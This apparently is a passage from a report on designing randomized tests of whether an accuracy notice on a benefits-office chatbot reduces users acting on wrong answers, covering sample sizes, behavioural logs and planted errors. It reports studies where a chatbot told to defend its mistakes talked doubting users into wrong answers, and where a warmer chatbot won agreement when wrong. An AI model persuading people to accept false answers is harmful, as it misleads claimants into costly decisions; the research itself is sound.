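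*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the designers have since shortened the warning, condensing the website's three introductory messages about the technology and its possible errors into one for the app. They say the text lost no clarity, but they don't report whether the change affected checking. GDS could have tested this by showing the old messages to half of new users and the new one to the rest. It would have had enough people, because the app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot officially launched there in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), though they have to opt in to use the chatbot.

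### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

Users can do much worse than a chatbot's 90% accuracy would suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

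| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming relevant conditions. This was partly because they left out necessary details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. They also failed to use good suggestions. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its conversations, about twice as often as its users listed one in their final answers.

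The benefits office needs human participants to test its notice, though having a language model play the user might save money. Bean and colleagues didn't test a notice, but they did use a language model to simulate patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario bore no relation to those of real people on the same task. The models in the study date from 2024 and newer ones know more medicine, but the researchers doubt that this alone would close the gap.

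### Designing the comparison

A test for the benefits office could follow six steps:

1. Name the harmful act. Here, it is making the wrong decision about a claim after reading a wrong answer.
2. Assign people at random to the notice, another version of it or no notice, and keep everything else the same.
3. Give participants invented cases on a test copy of the chatbot, with some answers that the office knows are wrong.
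4. Record whether they check, whether they find the error and what they decide.
5. Repeat the test after several weeks of use.
6. Before starting, write down the main outcome, the sample size and the result that would change the score.

For the second step, the office can copy the design of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, in which the four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. It should assign each person, rather than each question, to a group, because someone who has seen the notice once may remember it later.

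The planted errors should resemble the chatbot's real ones. GDS says the chatbot's inaccurate answers often deal with some parts of a question but not others, so the office should plant omissions as well as wrong figures. Outside reviewers may supply more examples. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, for example, reports mixed results from asking the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. Most answers in the test should still be right, so that participants don't become unusually suspicious and the office can see whether the notice makes them reject good advice.

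Asking people about the notice can't replace the fourth step. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of people who had seen no AI label reported having seen one. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged possible problems in their own conversations, such as overconfidence or invented facts. After two weeks, nearly all reported greater awareness of potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour.

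The fifth step accounts for habituation. Each person should keep the same version of the notice throughout, and the office should invite everyone back, including those who did badly the first time. It also needs to count dropouts in each group, because if the notice drives away the most cautious people, the group will look more reckless than it was. Bean and colleagues checked this and found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

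Writing the rule down first prevents the team from later choosing whichever outcome looks best, or from stopping as soon as the results look good. If a team checks a notice that has no effect at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its chance of wrongly concluding that the notice works rises from 5% to about 14%.

### How many people the test needs

The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. A useless notice would then appear to make a difference in 5% of tests, and a test would detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. If *p*₁ is the share of people who act on a wrong answer without the notice and *p*₂ the share with it, each group needs about:

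*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power.

| Act on a wrong answer without the notice | With the notice | Relative risk | Independent observations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 0.54 | 40 |
| 56% | 44% | 0.79 | 270 |
| 65% | 58.5% | 0.90 | 870 |
| 15% | 12% | 0.80 | 2,030 |

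The second and fourth rows have almost the same relative risk, but the fourth needs over seven times as many observations because the gap is only three percentage points. Larger claimed effects can be tested with fewer people. If the notice cut harmful reliance from 65% to 12.5%, as the office's first register implied, fewer than 20 people per group would probably be enough to show that it had some effect.

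The condition in the model entry is harder to meet because the whole range has to fall below 0.77, not just below 1. For an 80% chance of meeting it, the office would need about 150 people per group if the true relative risk were 0.54, and about 1,500 if it were 0.70. If the true relative risk were 0.90, a larger sample would make failure more certain, which is the right outcome for a notice that leaves the risk in level 4.

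The office could try to save money by asking each person several questions, but one person's answers tend to be similar. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the office needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if each came from a different person.

Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check and others never do, so the correlation can be high. Suppose that 200 people each get six answers, and that 80 of them check every answer, 60 check none, and the other 60 are divided evenly among one, two, three, four and five checks. Then ρ is about 0.72, and six answers from one person give only as much information as about 1.3 independent ones.

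With ρ at 0.7 and three wrong answers per person, the study needs 648 answers from 216 people, instead of 270 observations from 270 people. Tripling the planted errors per person therefore reduces the number of participants by only a fifth. Giving each person one wrong answer among several right ones requires only 54 more people and is closer to real use. The correlation may be lower for acting on wrong answers than for checking, and a small pilot could estimate it.

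### Behavioural traces

Logs of on-screen behaviour can help explain why a notice succeeds or fails. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave them plausible false information. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, tab switches and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers then compared these logs with how much the false information affected people's work.

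In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text. In the article and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance spent time reading the task before turning to the chatbot, but nobody with high overreliance did. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.

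Nine people paused and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer anyway. One participant wrote that after a discussion "it convinced me". For a team that plans to count signs of doubt, this means that a user who shows doubt doesn't necessarily reject the answer. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its mistakes, so a deployed chatbot might back down more often.

Liu and colleagues found correlations and say that they have too little data for a predictive model. People may also copy quickly because they are short of time, and each task had a 15-minute limit. Claimants rarely paste a chatbot's answer into a document, so the benefits office would need different traces:

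| Trace | What it suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the linked guidance | An attempt to check | Whether the claimant found the error |
| Scrolls to the relevant rule and stays there | Reading | Whether the claimant understood it |
| Asks the chatbot if it is sure | Doubt | Whether the reply repeated the error |
| Starts or abandons a claim | A decision | Whether the answer caused it |

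If the notice doubled the number of people who opened the guidance, but just as many acted on wrong answers as before, the office would know to work on the guidance and would have no grounds for lowering the risk score.

### Withholding notices and planting errors

The office runs the test because it doesn't know whether the notice works. Some people will object that the comparison group loses the notice's protection if it works, but a notice can also lead people to reject right answers and miss money. If the test uses invented cases, nobody in either group loses a benefit. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, but the scenarios left out the stress of a real illness. Invented benefits cases would have a similar limitation, because participants would have no rent at stake.

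Deliberately giving real claimants wrong answers would be indefensible, but the office can learn from the mistakes its chatbot already makes. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes how automated monitoring of the live service flags possible problems for human review. When the benefits office's reviewers found a wrong answer, they could immediately give the claimant the right one and ask what the claimant had already done. If the office had assigned versions of the notice at random, it could compare those replies between groups.

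Employees are a different case, because an employer can control what happens to their work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff catch them, much as companies send fake phishing emails. Unannounced drills are more realistic but riskier, and where a mistake could be catastrophic, the authors would allow them only in a separate training environment. In the benefits office, the software could hold back every answer with a planted mistake, even if a caseworker approved it.

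Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice, or lead them to switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend checking morale and debriefing staff afterwards.

The law may also rule out a group with no notice. An office covered by the EU AI Act generally couldn't remove the statement that users are talking to an AI, but it could show that statement to everyone and vary only the accuracy disclaimer. If a rule required the disclaimer too, the office could compare the minimum wording with a more specific instruction, such as "check the savings limit on the linked page". That comparison would measure what the more specific wording adds, but it couldn't justify any credit for the minimum wording, because there would be no group without a disclaimer.

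### Harms too rare to count

The office ultimately cares about claimants who lose more than £20,000, but such losses are too rare for it to test a notice by counting them. In the earlier example, one consequential answer in 1,000 led to such a loss. To detect a reduction of a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, the office would need about 1.5 million consequential answers per group. At 10,000 a year, the test would take about 300 years. Detecting even a halving of the rate would take about 47,000 answers per group, or more than nine years in total.

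The office therefore needs to measure a more common outcome that leads to the loss. Acting on a planted wrong answer is a good choice, because a claimant who doesn't act on the error doesn't lose money through it. Opening a link to the guidance is a weaker choice, because people can read the guidance and still get the answer wrong. The planted errors should include expensive ones, such as wrongly telling someone that they don't qualify. Otherwise, a notice that only stopped people from acting on £10 mistakes would pass the test but prevent almost none of the loss.

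### When a result goes out of date

GDS built GOV.UK Chat to move to new models as they become available, and it treats upgrades as routine. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that treatments can lose effectiveness and suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes. Each test result should therefore record the model version, the exact wording of the notice and the date.

Some changes don't require a new test of the notice. If an update halves the number of wrong answers and the remaining errors are of the same kind, the office can keep its estimate of how people respond to each error and halve the expected number of losses.

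But an update can also change how convincing the errors are. A better model may make fewer obvious mistakes and leave mainly subtle ones, which the warning Nahar and colleagues tested did less to expose. An update that makes the model friendlier could also increase harmful reliance, even if the notice stays the same. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants a warm or a neutral chatbot, and people agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong.

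After a major model update, the office can rerun the test with new participants and the same invented cases, replacing any planted errors that the new model no longer makes. If it doesn't rerun the test within a set period, say three months, the credit should lapse and the likelihood should return to 4.
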